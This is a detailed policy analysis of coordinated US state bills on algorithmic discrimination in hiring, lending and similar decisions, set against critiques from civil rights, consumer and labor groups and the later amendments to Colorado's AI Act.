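# Civil rights, consumer and AI safety critiques of coordinated US state AI bills

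## The coordinated state bills and their critics

Software screens job applicants, scores loan applications and helps decide who gets medical care, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on how companies may use it. Starting in 2023, a bipartisan network of state legislators, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, worked on similar bills meant to keep such systems from discriminating. Colorado passed the first of them in May 2024. Consumer, civil rights and labor organizations mostly shared the aim but complained that exemptions and weak enforcement would let companies avoid the rules. AI safety advocates focused on catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models and supported separate bills in California and New York.

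### The working group

The network grew out of work on privacy law. While helping write Connecticut's 2022 data privacy act, James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, began comparing notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator working on Colorado's. Maroney told a conference that common definitions would make it easier for companies to comply, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. More than 60 lawmakers began meeting in September 2023. By October 2024 the group had over 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

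Maroney chaired the steering committee and sponsored Connecticut's SB 2, the text that others followed. Rodriguez, Colorado's Senate majority leader, worked closely with him on SB 24-205, which became the Colorado AI Act. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who chaired a House committee on AI, offered the group its best chance of passing a law in a conservative state. He introduced a broad bill, then narrowed it in 2025 after business and free-market groups objected.

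No member of the working group had to adopt a common text. In a December 2024 open letter published by IAPP, about sixty members agreed on a few principles, including a right to know when AI makes an important decision about one's life. They added that a model bill written by some members did not imply that the others endorsed it. "The working group's bill" is therefore shorthand for several related drafts.

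The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, convened the meetings. According to Future of Privacy Forum (2024), lawmakers set the agenda, outside experts joined the open sessions, and only lawmakers and staff could attend the others. FPF gets over 90 percent of its money from the private sector, but the attack that ended its role came from free-market critics. In January 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's part in promoting the bills. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants* recounts the episode. Other critics pointed to FPF's government grants.

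On February 25 Polonetsky announced that FPF was withdrawing so that misperceptions of the group would not damage FPF's nonpartisan standing. He wrote that the grants had never paid for the group's work and that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had written with a conservative Texas foundation. But a speaker on Tech Policy Press described Capriglione's first version as "basically a version of the multi-state working group bill". Both accounts can be true, since Capriglione could have borrowed from other legislators without FPF's help. The group continued after FPF's withdrawal. In May, Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported that the group's members were preparing a letter against a federal proposal to suspend enforcement of state AI laws.

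### The shared template

Colorado's Act as passed in 2024 shows the design most fully. (The state amended it in May 2026, as a legal note on Mondaq records.) Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) went through it provision by provision in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*. All three worked for FPF, which was still convening the group at the time. If an employer in Denver turns down an applicant whom a hiring program ranked low, the firm that built the program is the *developer* and the employer is the *deployer*.

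The Act's duties apply to any *high-risk AI system*, meaning one that makes, or is a *substantial factor* in making, a *consequential decision*. A consequential decision has a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A system's output is a substantial factor if it helps make the decision and could change the outcome. The Act therefore covers the ranking program even if a manager signed the rejection, provided that the ranking could have changed the result.

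Other bills set this threshold differently. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, rank the wordings from "facilitating" a decision at the low end, through "substantial factor", to "controlling factor" at the high end. Industry found "substantial factor" unclear, and civil rights groups feared that it still protected too few people.

Developers and deployers must both use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*, which means unlawful differential treatment of, or unlawful impact on, a protected group that results from using an AI system. Because this is a *duty of care* rather than a ban, a biased result does not break the law if the company acted reasonably. A company that meets the Act's other requirements gets a *rebuttable presumption* that it used reasonable care, so the attorney general must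 prove otherwise. The August 2024 version of California's AB 2930, a related bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was stricter and would have barred companies from using or supplying a tool once an assessment had identified a reasonable risk of discrimination.

The developer must give the deployer a summary of the kinds of data used to train the system, its known limitations, and an account of how the developer tested it and tried to reduce discrimination. It must also post a shorter statement on its website. If the developer learns from its own testing or a credible report from a deployer that the system has caused discrimination, or probably has, it must inform the attorney general and all known deployers within ninety days. Connecticut's bill did not require this notice to the attorney general.

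**What the deployer must assess and disclose.** The employer must run a risk management program and complete an *impact assessment* every year and within ninety days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, performance measures and discrimination risks, and the steps taken to address those risks. The employer must also review the system for discrimination every year, publish a summary of the high-risk systems it uses, and notify the attorney general within ninety days of discovering that one has caused discrimination. It doesn't have to submit its assessments routinely or have an outsider check them.

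The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system no later than when it makes the decision. If it rejects an applicant, it must give the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed and what kinds of data the system processed. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where that is technically feasible and in the applicant's interest.

**Who enforces.** Only the attorney general does. The Act creates no *private right of action*, so the applicant cannot sue under it.

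### The critics and their positions

The fullest joint list of demands is a statement on Connecticut's 2025 version of SB 2, which the ACLU of Connecticut posted and nine organizations signed. The signers included Consumer Reports, a product-testing and advocacy nonprofit; the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group; the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research organization; the state AFL-CIO; and the NAACP's state conference. They wanted to keep the bill's notices, assessments, explanations and appeal to a human. They also asked lawmakers to ban the sale or use of discriminatory systems, make companies fix the harms their assessments uncovered, stop firms from evading the law by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's choice, and let individuals sue.

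The critics emphasized different issues. Consumer Reports pressed for a definition that businesses could not sidestep and for explanations clear enough to act on. Matthew Scherer of CDT repeatedly stressed independent audits. EPIC wrote in *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) that the Colorado bill had "significant weaknesses" but gave people important rights, and it singled out the lack of a private right of action. The requests to count workers as "consumers" and to give public employees the same rights as private ones reflect labor's interests.

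Few of these groups opposed the bills outright. EPIC (2025) testified in support of SB 2 and commended Maroney. The ACLU of Connecticut's *S.B. 2* (2025) also supported the bill but urged stronger anti-discrimination language. Consumer Reports (2025) took the position "Support if Amended" on the same bill, although a year earlier it had registered simply as a supporter of Colorado's bill, according to the lobbying record in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The ACLU of Colorado and the teachers' union AFT Colorado registered there as "amending", as did Google and Microsoft, though the two companies presumably wanted different amendments. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, and a railway workers' union opposed the Colorado bill outright.

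AI safety groups stood apart from this debate. Encode, a youth-led advocacy organization, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems. The gap that mattered to such groups was that the template's high-risk duties do not cover a model that makes no decision about anyone's job or loan, however dangerous its other abilities. Some people took part in both efforts. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who later sponsored the RAISE Act on frontier models, signed the working group's letter.

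Business groups attacked the same bills as too burdensome, and Modugno (2024) testified against Colorado's for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce.

### The dispute of spring 2024

The Colorado AFL-CIO registered its opposition on April 12, 2024, two days after the bill was introduced. It objected to self-reporting. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) explained in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* that, under the Colorado and Connecticut bills, a company would report any discrimination it found to the attorney general, and neither the government nor an independent body would test the systems. Kjersten Forseth, who represented the federation, told them that this gave huge companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer".

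The text of the Colorado Act supports much of the complaint. Deployers must check for discrimination every year, but they choose their own methods, so a company that tests gently will have little to report. Rice and colleagues defended that flexibility, arguing that standards for bias audits were still undeveloped, but acknowledged the critics' fear that companies would simply declare themselves fair. New York City's experience suggests that requiring audits would not have solved the problem by itself. The city had required bias audits of hiring tools, yet a 2024 study that Rice and colleagues cite checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audit reports. The city's law covered only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion.

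Meanwhile, critics also charged that industry had written the bills. In March 2024 The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a confidential model bill from Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, and found very similar language in bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. A Workday executive had also presented the company's ideas to the working group on March 1. The company had an obvious stake because a job applicant was suing it, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denied.

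Critics objected most to a borrowed line that limited regulation to tools built or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Scherer called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law", arguing that without audits no employer would admit that software was in control. Workday answered that the law should distinguish such tools from those that only advise an informed and accountable human. Its spokesperson called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool".

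The charge is well supported in California, where Bauer-Kahan's own press release quoted a Workday executive who was pleased to have contributed to the bill. The evidence for Connecticut is more mixed. Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its model bill, and The Record judged key language in his bill to be nearly verbatim. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026), a study by the ACLU and Brown University, later compared 1,804 bills with Workday's model by computer. It counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in it. The results largely agreed with The Record's, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold. The study used only the latest version of each bill, so this result does not rule out a high similarity in the early draft. The communications workers'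 union still listed Colorado and Connecticut among at least eleven states with "Workday Bills" in 2026 (CWA, 2026).

Colorado's enacted text omits the line that critics opposed most. Its "substantial factor" test, a term that first appeared in SB 2, covers a tool that could alter an outcome without controlling it. But like Workday's model, the Act has companies do their own assessments and gives individuals no right to sue. Labor and consumer groups continued to fight both features.

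Maroney replied at a news conference on April 18, 2024, with Rodriguez, Capriglione and other members beside him. He said industry was spending heavily to defeat the bills it was accused of writing. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, had advertised against his bill, and one of its lobbyists had emailed him a rewrite that kept only the section on election deepfakes, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation*. He also said he had worked with "people from industry, from academia, from civil society".

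The spending was real, but it does not refute the charge, because the industry was divided. A leading technology lobbyist told Semafor that the Connecticut bill had "a lot of merit". Workday later downgraded its position on AB 2930 from "endorse" to "support if amended", though, Pluribus News reported. Maroney has better evidence on consultation. CDT was in contact with him about strengthening the bill, and Rice and colleagues note that many bills of this type borrowed exceptions in their definition of discrimination from a model act by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

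SB 2 passed Connecticut's Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17. It was the only one of seven such bills to succeed, according to Cohen Milstein's *Attempts to Regulate AI’s Hidden Hand in Americans’ Lives Flounder* (2024). By then, the Colorado AFL-CIO had softened its registered position from opposing to amending, and then to monitoring. In December, the Colorado AFL-CIO joined CDT, EPIC, Consumer Reports and others in a letter, published by Consumer Federation of America (2024), that welcomed the law and asked for stronger enforcement. The coalition's slides for legislators, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, list the Act's broad definition of covered systems first among the things the groups liked.

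## Virginia and Maryland: definitions and exemptions

In February 2025 Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, and a Maryland Senate committee heard testimony on SB 936. Both bills kept most of the duties in Colorado's Act but changed the definitions that determine when those duties apply. The law firm Faegre Drinker described Virginia's wording as more "industry-friendly" than Colorado's in *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). Consumer Reports (2025) told Virginia senators that it would oppose HB 2094 unless they amended it. EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America told them the same in a joint letter.

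Suppose an employer's tool ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter approves the top 20 for interviews without changing the list. Colorado's 2024 test covers the tool because the ranking could have changed the outcome. In Virginia, the employer could have concluded on several grounds that it owed the other 480 applicants no notice.

### Intent and human review

The final text of Virginia's HB 2094, the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025), covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision or to be a substantial factor in one. Maryland's SB 936, *Consumer Protection* (Maryland General Assembly, 2025), had the same wording when it was introduced. Eric Null (2025), testifying on the Maryland bill for CDT, objected that a developer could avoid coverage by adding a line such as "Use only with human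 supervision" to its documentation. In his example, an employer could then point to that line.

An attorney general could argue that the tool's design and the vendor's sales pitch are better evidence of its purpose than a disclaimer. But the attorney general would first have to learn that the tool existed and then prove someone's intent, which Colorado's test does not require.

Critics sometimes made the intent test sound narrower than it was. EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) quoted the words about deciding "autonomously" but left out systems meant to be a substantial factor in a decision. The omission made little difference in Virginia, because an output was a substantial factor only if it could alter the outcome and was the "principal basis" for the decision. "Principal basis" meant using the output without "human review, oversight, involvement,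 or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human".

The recruiter reviewed the list, so on the most natural reading the law did not cover the tool, even if the recruiter paid little attention. Null warned that such review can be a rubber stamp and pointed to ProPublica's reporting on the insurer Cigna, which used an algorithm to reject claims in bulk and threatened to fire a physician who objected.

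A court could also have read Virginia's definition to mean that an output was the principal basis for a decision if *either* human review or meaningful consideration was missing. A recruiter who clicked "approve" after ten seconds would not have given the list meaningful consideration, and the bill required courts to construe its protections broadly. But the employer would have been the first to judge whether the definition applied, and probably nobody else would have reviewed that judgment.

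The same complaint is weaker against Maryland's bill, SB 936, which joined its tests with "or". An output "capable of altering the outcome" was therefore a substantial factor even if a person reviewed it, so the recruiter's approval would not have helped a Maryland employer. EPIC's testimony, *(Maryland) S.B. 936*, called this definition much narrower than Colorado's, but the two are close on this point.

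The employer could also have argued that its tool was exempt, because both bills excluded systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task" or "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision". EPIC thought that these exclusions came from the European Union's AI Act and feared that companies would call résumé screening narrow and procedural. The second exclusion seems to fit the ranking tool even better, since the recruiter's assessment came afterward. A court might have rejected that argument, because the tool's ranking was the only assessment that 480 people received.

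### Workers and notice

Both bills protected "consumers", a term that excluded anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". Null concluded that job applicants and employees would get no protection, although both bills listed access to employment among the consequential decisions. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins thought that Virginia's bill, HB 2094, might cover applicants because of that list. The bill's exemption for AI systems acquired for federal agencies supports the firm's reading, because it excluded systems used in decisions about employment or housing. Mentioning employment there would be pointless if the bill never protected applicants. The contradiction may have been a drafting mistake. Until a court resolved it, employers could have relied on the reading that suited them.

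In Virginia, an employer might have owed applicants nothing even if it accepted that the bill covered them and its tool. The bill required an employer to disclose an AI system only when using it "to interact with a consumer", and a tool that scores résumés in the background does not interact with applicants. Consumer Reports gave the similar example of a landlord who uses AI to rate a tenant, where the tenant deals only with the landlord. The employer had to give reasons and offer an appeal only if the rejection relied on personal data that the applicant had not supplied, so a rejection based on a ranking of résumés alone would require neither. Maryland's bill had neither limit, but both bills let a company refuse an appeal that it judged not to be in the person's "best interest".

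The applicant would therefore have received an ordinary rejection. Neither bill required an employer that concluded the law did not cover it to tell anyone. An applicant who did not know about the ranking could not complain about it, and Virginia's attorney general needed reasonable cause to suspect a violation before demanding documents. HB 2094 required companies to prove that they qualified for the exemptions in one section of the bill, but it did not require them to prove that they fell outside the definitions, on which the employer would have based most of its arguments.

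CDT proposed replacing the high-risk definition. Null asked Maryland to drop the intent and substantial-factor tests and borrow from California's AB 2885, a 2024 law that covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions". Under that definition, the law would cover the ranking tool because it assisted the recruiter, regardless of what its vendor intended or how closely the recruiter read the list. That change alone would not have guaranteed the applicant a notice. Null also wanted "consumer" to mean any state resident, and Virginia would have needed to rewrite its rule about interaction.

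Consumer Reports proposed a narrower definition for Virginia, close to Colorado's, under which an output must both assist in the decision and be able to change it. Both proposals cover the ranking tool, but they differ on software that helps without affecting the result. CDT's wording would arguably cover such software, for example a program that reformats résumés.

The cost argument is strongest for such minor tools. In *Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, the R Street Institute argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on small and mid-sized businesses. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 936* (2025) called the disclosure duties burdensome. Maryland's attorney general estimated that public enforcement would require up to 11 more staff and $1.4 million in the first year, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025), though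 the legislature's analysts doubted that the need could be known yet. Those estimates were for SB 936 as introduced, and a broader definition would presumably have raised them.

### Trade secrets and exempt industries

Virginia's HB 2094 let companies withhold trade secrets, information that could create a security risk, and "other confidential or proprietary information protected under state or federal law". Maryland's exemption for developers did not require proprietary information to be protected by law, so a developer could apparently withhold whatever it regarded as proprietary.

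Vendors have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since competitors could copy a ranking method that the law forced a vendor to reveal. Null answered that SB 936 did not require developers to disclose source code or training data. They had to tell customers how to use a system and what its limitations were, which responsible vendors already do. This is a good answer for the documents that a vendor gives an employer. SB 936 also required a public web page describing the "key parameters" behind a system's output, which might be more useful to a competitor. However, that requirement applied to deployers, and the exemption covered only developers.

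Virginia's bill, HB 2094, went further and let companies withhold trade secrets from the attorney general, its only enforcer. Consumer Reports pointed out that the attorney general is not a competitor. Under the bill, material that companies gave the attorney general was also exempt from the state's public-records law, and that exemption should have addressed much of the concern about leaks. The bill did require companies to state when they were withholding a trade secret, so the attorney general would at least have known that something was missing.

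Both bills exempted insurers under state supervision. Virginia's also treated banks and mortgage lenders as compliant if one of their regulators had published guidance or rules that applied to high-risk AI. The case for these exemptions is that specialist regulators already examine such companies, and a second set of rules could duplicate or contradict the first. Virginia's insurance exemption referred expressly to existing rules against unfair discrimination. Null accepted part of this argument and suggested that complying with one set of rules should satisfy both where the requirements were substantially similar. HB 2094 already applied a similar test to companies following federal standards, which had to be "substantially equivalent or more stringent". The legislature could have applied it to banks and insurers too.

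Both bills exempted certain services of organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Consumer Reports objected that HIPAA serves a different purpose, and a hospital can indeed keep records confidential while using a biased tool. But the exemption was narrower than EPIC suggested when it described health care providers as an exempt industry. It applied to AI recommendations that took effect only if a clinician acted on them, and to functions such as administration and quality measurement. A clinician's judgment gives patients some protection, although Null cited a disability rights group's warning that clinicians tend to defer to algorithms.

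The bills also listed exempt products, 19 kinds in Virginia and 17 in Maryland, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and "artificial intelligence-enabled video games". Employers use games to test job applicants, and Null cited research by CDT and a disability organization in which disabled workers described digital hiring assessments, including games, as discriminatory and hard to use. Null proposed exempting a listed product only when nobody uses it to make a consequential decision. The law would then cover games used to test applicants but still exempt ordinary calculators and entertainment.

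### Evidence from New York City

The critics' main evidence came from Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required New York City employers to commission and publish annual bias audits of certain hiring tools and to notify applicants. Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies solely on a tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore cover a tool even if a recruiter approves its results. But employers judge for themselves how much weight the ranking carries, so two employers with the same tool can reach different answers.

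For *Null Compliance* (2024), the source of the low audit figures mentioned earlier, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look up the 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and notices to applicants from only 13 employers. Consumer Reports, a critic of the Virginia bill, took part in the research, according to EPIC.

An employer with no published audit may have broken the law, but it may also have no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or still be looking for an auditor. A missing notice proves little, because employers can send notices by email. Wright and colleagues therefore concluded that they could measure compliance but not non-compliance, and they called this "null compliance".

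Null went beyond this evidence in testifying that companies had "almost entirely ignored" the law. The study supports the narrower complaint that outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one evading its duties. The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that each group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the most-selected group's, the threshold in a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private to avoid lawsuits.

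A later audit by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli offers stronger evidence of violations. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the auditors judged the city's enforcement ineffective.

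These were only potential violations. They suggest that definitions were only part of the problem, since the city had missed problems at companies it had already examined. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants were unlikely to complain about tools they had never heard of.

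### A duty of care without a ban

EPIC also objected to the bills' legal standard, which better definitions would not have changed. In its Maryland testimony, it argued that civil rights laws forbid discrimination outright, whereas these bills required only reasonable care to protect people from it. EPIC thought this treated discrimination by software as less serious than discrimination by a person. Consumer Reports added that courts might apply the weaker standard to older civil rights laws.

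HB 2094 did not repeal that older law, and Consumer Reports acknowledged that a company could comply with the bill and still violate employment law. The bill also defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" treatment or impact, so banning employers from it would partly have repeated existing prohibitions. Extending the ban to developers would have added more because, as Wright and colleagues explain, employment discrimination law focuses on the employer's decision, for which software companies are typically not directly responsible. The worry about older law is harder to assess, because Consumer Reports gave no example of a court weakening a civil rights statute in this way.

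Among the critics, Null generally supported the duty of care for developers, while EPIC urged Maryland to remove it.

### The fate of the bills

HB 2094 would have made Virginia the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive law on discrimination by high-risk AI, as WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) noted. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, according to Plural Policy (2025).

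Youngkin argued that the bill would burden businesses, especially small ones, and that existing laws protected consumers. Free-market and conservative groups had made much the same case. The R Street Institute called the bill "burdensome and unnecessary" in its *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), and ALEC Action's *Opposition to Virginia HB2094 (2025)* (2025) urged Youngkin to rely on existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. EPIC welcomed the veto because it thought the bill was too weak. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), it warned other states not to copy the bill's loopholes.

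Some advocates of regulation had wanted the bill signed, and *Victory in Virginia* quotes one of them, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition. Without the veto, HB 2094 would probably have entitled tenants to reasons and a chance to appeal if a landlord's software rejected them on the basis of outside records, with no human review. EPIC thought a law with so many loopholes was worse than waiting, and hoped to work on a better bill the following year.

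In Maryland the same groups were more willing to support a bill with similar flaws, SB 936. Its sponsor, Senator Katie Fry Hester, had offered amendments that EPIC believed would close the main loopholes. Consumer Reports supported the bill with amendments in its February 2025 letter, and the state AFL-CIO took the same position, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025). The bill never left committee, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists it as dead on April 8. Legislators instead enacted the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 956*, which directed a workgroup to recommend how the state should regulate AI in decisions that affect people's livelihoods.

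## Colorado and Connecticut: enforcement and amendments

Virginia and Maryland never enacted their bills. Colorado enacted SB 24-205, then delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it before any company had to comply. Connecticut's Senate narrowed SB 2, and the House did not pass it. Colorado's amendments weakened the law's duties more than its enforcement, although critics say that changes like these gutted enforcement. Enforcement in Colorado was weak from the start, and neither the 2024 Act nor its replacement lets an affected person sue under it.

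### Enforcement under the 2024 Act

The 2024 Act made each violation an unfair trade practice. Consumers can normally sue over such practices, but the Act denied them that right and let only the attorney general enforce it, which also excluded local district attorneys. In their slides for legislators, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, labor and consumer groups complained that this removed the most effective enforcement tool in the state's consumer law.

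Rice, in *SB 189*, describes a second defense that companies had besides the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A company that had broken a requirement could still avoid liability by showing that it had found and fixed the violation itself and followed a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards agency.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that the presumption would make it harder for victims to prove discrimination. Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* raised a similar objection. This fear goes somewhat beyond the Act's text, because the presumption concerned the Act's own duty of care, which victims could not enforce in court. Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* notes that the Act left older discrimination laws in place, but also predicts that companies'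 compliance records would be used as evidence in suits under those laws. The presumption might therefore have had some influence on those suits.

The December 2024 letter published by Consumer Federation of America asked Colorado to let consumers and district attorneys sue, to ban discriminatory systems outright, and to drop "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and defenses. The slides proposed that a company should escape liability by fixing a violation only if it could show that the mistake was unintentional, affected fewer than 100 people, and would have been missed by a reasonably careful check. They also said that impact assessments should check whether a tool measures what it is supposed to measure and whether it breaks labor, privacy or consumer law, and that explanations should tell people what they could do to get a different decision, as Minnesota's privacy law requires.

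The groups also said the Act was already a compromise. An early draft, for example, would have let companies withhold anything they considered confidential or proprietary. The groups negotiated to limit this to trade secrets and to require companies to tell consumers when they withheld one. They warned that if industry reopened such provisions, they would push for stricter rules on companies.

### The argument over private lawsuits

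EFF supports a private right of action, which lets people sue over violations themselves, because no agency has enough staff to pursue every violation and industries sometimes capture the agencies that regulate them. Illinois and Texas give people similar rights over biometric data such as face scans, but only Illinois lets people sue, and EFF thinks people there are much better protected because of it. Supporters add that Americans usually assert their rights in court, including the right not to be discriminated against at work.

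The comparison is less one-sided than EFF suggests. Texas's attorney general won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 under the state's biometric law, so a determined public enforcer can win large sums. But that case took a large office and a famous defendant, and an attorney general is much less likely to pursue an employer that rejects a few hundred applicants with a biased tool.

Workday, the software company whose model bill had left out private suits, feared that courts would rule inconsistently on the same technology. Other businesses worried about cost. Illinois's experience gives both concerns some support. Its legislature limited damages under the state's biometric law in 2024, after the state supreme court had ruled that every scan could be a new violation. But a legislature can cap damages from the start or require notice before a suit, so Illinois's experience is a better argument for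 limiting private suits than for excluding them.

Consumer Reports asked Colorado for either a private right of action or more money for the attorney general. Either would help only if people could learn that a company had used AI on them, which is why the coalition emphasized disclosure so strongly.

### Connecticut and Texas

Connecticut's SB 2 also lacked a right to sue, which was one of the requests in a joint statement posted by the ACLU of Connecticut. At the bill's 2025 hearing, the ACLU said it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The state NAACP had signed the joint statement, but it opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

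In May 2025 the Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 with an amendment that cut back the duties on private companies. The amendment did not remove a right to sue, because the bill did not contain one. The House never voted on the bill, and Governor Lamont had remained opposed.

In May 2026, Lamont signed a different bill, SB 5, which combines employment rules with provisions on frontier models. Since October 1, the state has required employers to disclose whether AI was involved in mass layoffs when they file the advance notice required by the federal WARN Act (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The disclosure could help workers and researchers see where AI is replacing people, but it would not tell a dismissed worker whether software was used to select who was dismissed, or whether the selection was fair. Unions had asked for a right to sue so that workers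 would not have to depend on the state to act.

In Texas, Capriglione's 2025 rewrite removed impact assessments for private companies. The resulting law prohibits them from developing or deploying AI with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, so it does not cover most of the accidental bias the assessments were meant to find.

### Delay and replacement in Colorado

Polis signed the 2024 Act with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. In 2025 five other prominent Colorado Democrats pressed legislators to delay it, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). One of them was Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce the Act.

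Negotiations over a rewrite of the 2024 law failed in the regular 2025 session, and Polis called a special session for August, partly to try again. The main bill, the AI Sunshine Act, began as a substitute for the law. More than 50 civil society groups supported it, including CDT and the ACLU of Colorado, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*. When talks collapsed again, legislators reduced the bill to a delay of the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Consumer Reports had opposed a delay, saying it would reward technology companies and venture capitalists for refusing to bargain seriously.

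Polis then convened a policy work group, which started in October 2025 and unanimously approved a framework in March 2026. Government Technology describes the group's members as organizations representing consumers, hospitals, school districts, and companies that make or use technology. The consumer representatives therefore accepted the compromise, but this did not commit the wider coalition that signed the 2024 letter.

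Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, introduced most of the framework as SB 26-189 on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum attributes the change to Polis's wish to spare startups, complaints about compliance costs for small businesses, and the failure of other states to pass similar laws, which had left Colorado on its own.

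### What the new law dropped and kept

The 2026 law regulates *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), software that processes personal data to help make decisions about people. Its duties apply when the software "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management program and annual impact assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
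| Reporting discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Public statement about systems | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | Describes the system's purpose and the decision | Kept in shorter form; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; data details on request |
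| Correction of personal data | Yes | Kept, except for opinions, predictions and scores |
| Appeal to a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Company defenses | Rebuttable presumption; defense for violations found and fixed | Both dropped; 60-day cure period until 2030 |
| Private right of action | None | None |

In the earlier example of the Denver applicant whom a hiring program ranked low, the employer can meet its first duty with a notice on its careers page. After a rejection, it must tell the applicant what part the program played, and on request it must name the program, its developer and the sources of the data. The applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the ranking. Nobody has to test whether the program ranks women or older people lower. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists such testing among the "important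 safety and testing requirements" that legislators removed.

The required explanation is also weaker. The coalition had listed a right to the "principal reasons" for a decision among the Act's best features. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a description of the decision and of the software's role in it, which an employer could arguably provide without saying why it rejected someone. The attorney general's rules might require employers to give those reasons.

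Some of the changes favored the critics. The text expressly counts employees and job applicants as consumers, and it drops the exemption that had spared small employers from most of the governance duties. It also defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has training and the authority to override the decision, considers the relevant evidence, and does not default to the software's output. This definition addresses the complaint about rubber-stamping better than the 2024 Act did, although an employer can still refuse the review as commercially unreasonable.

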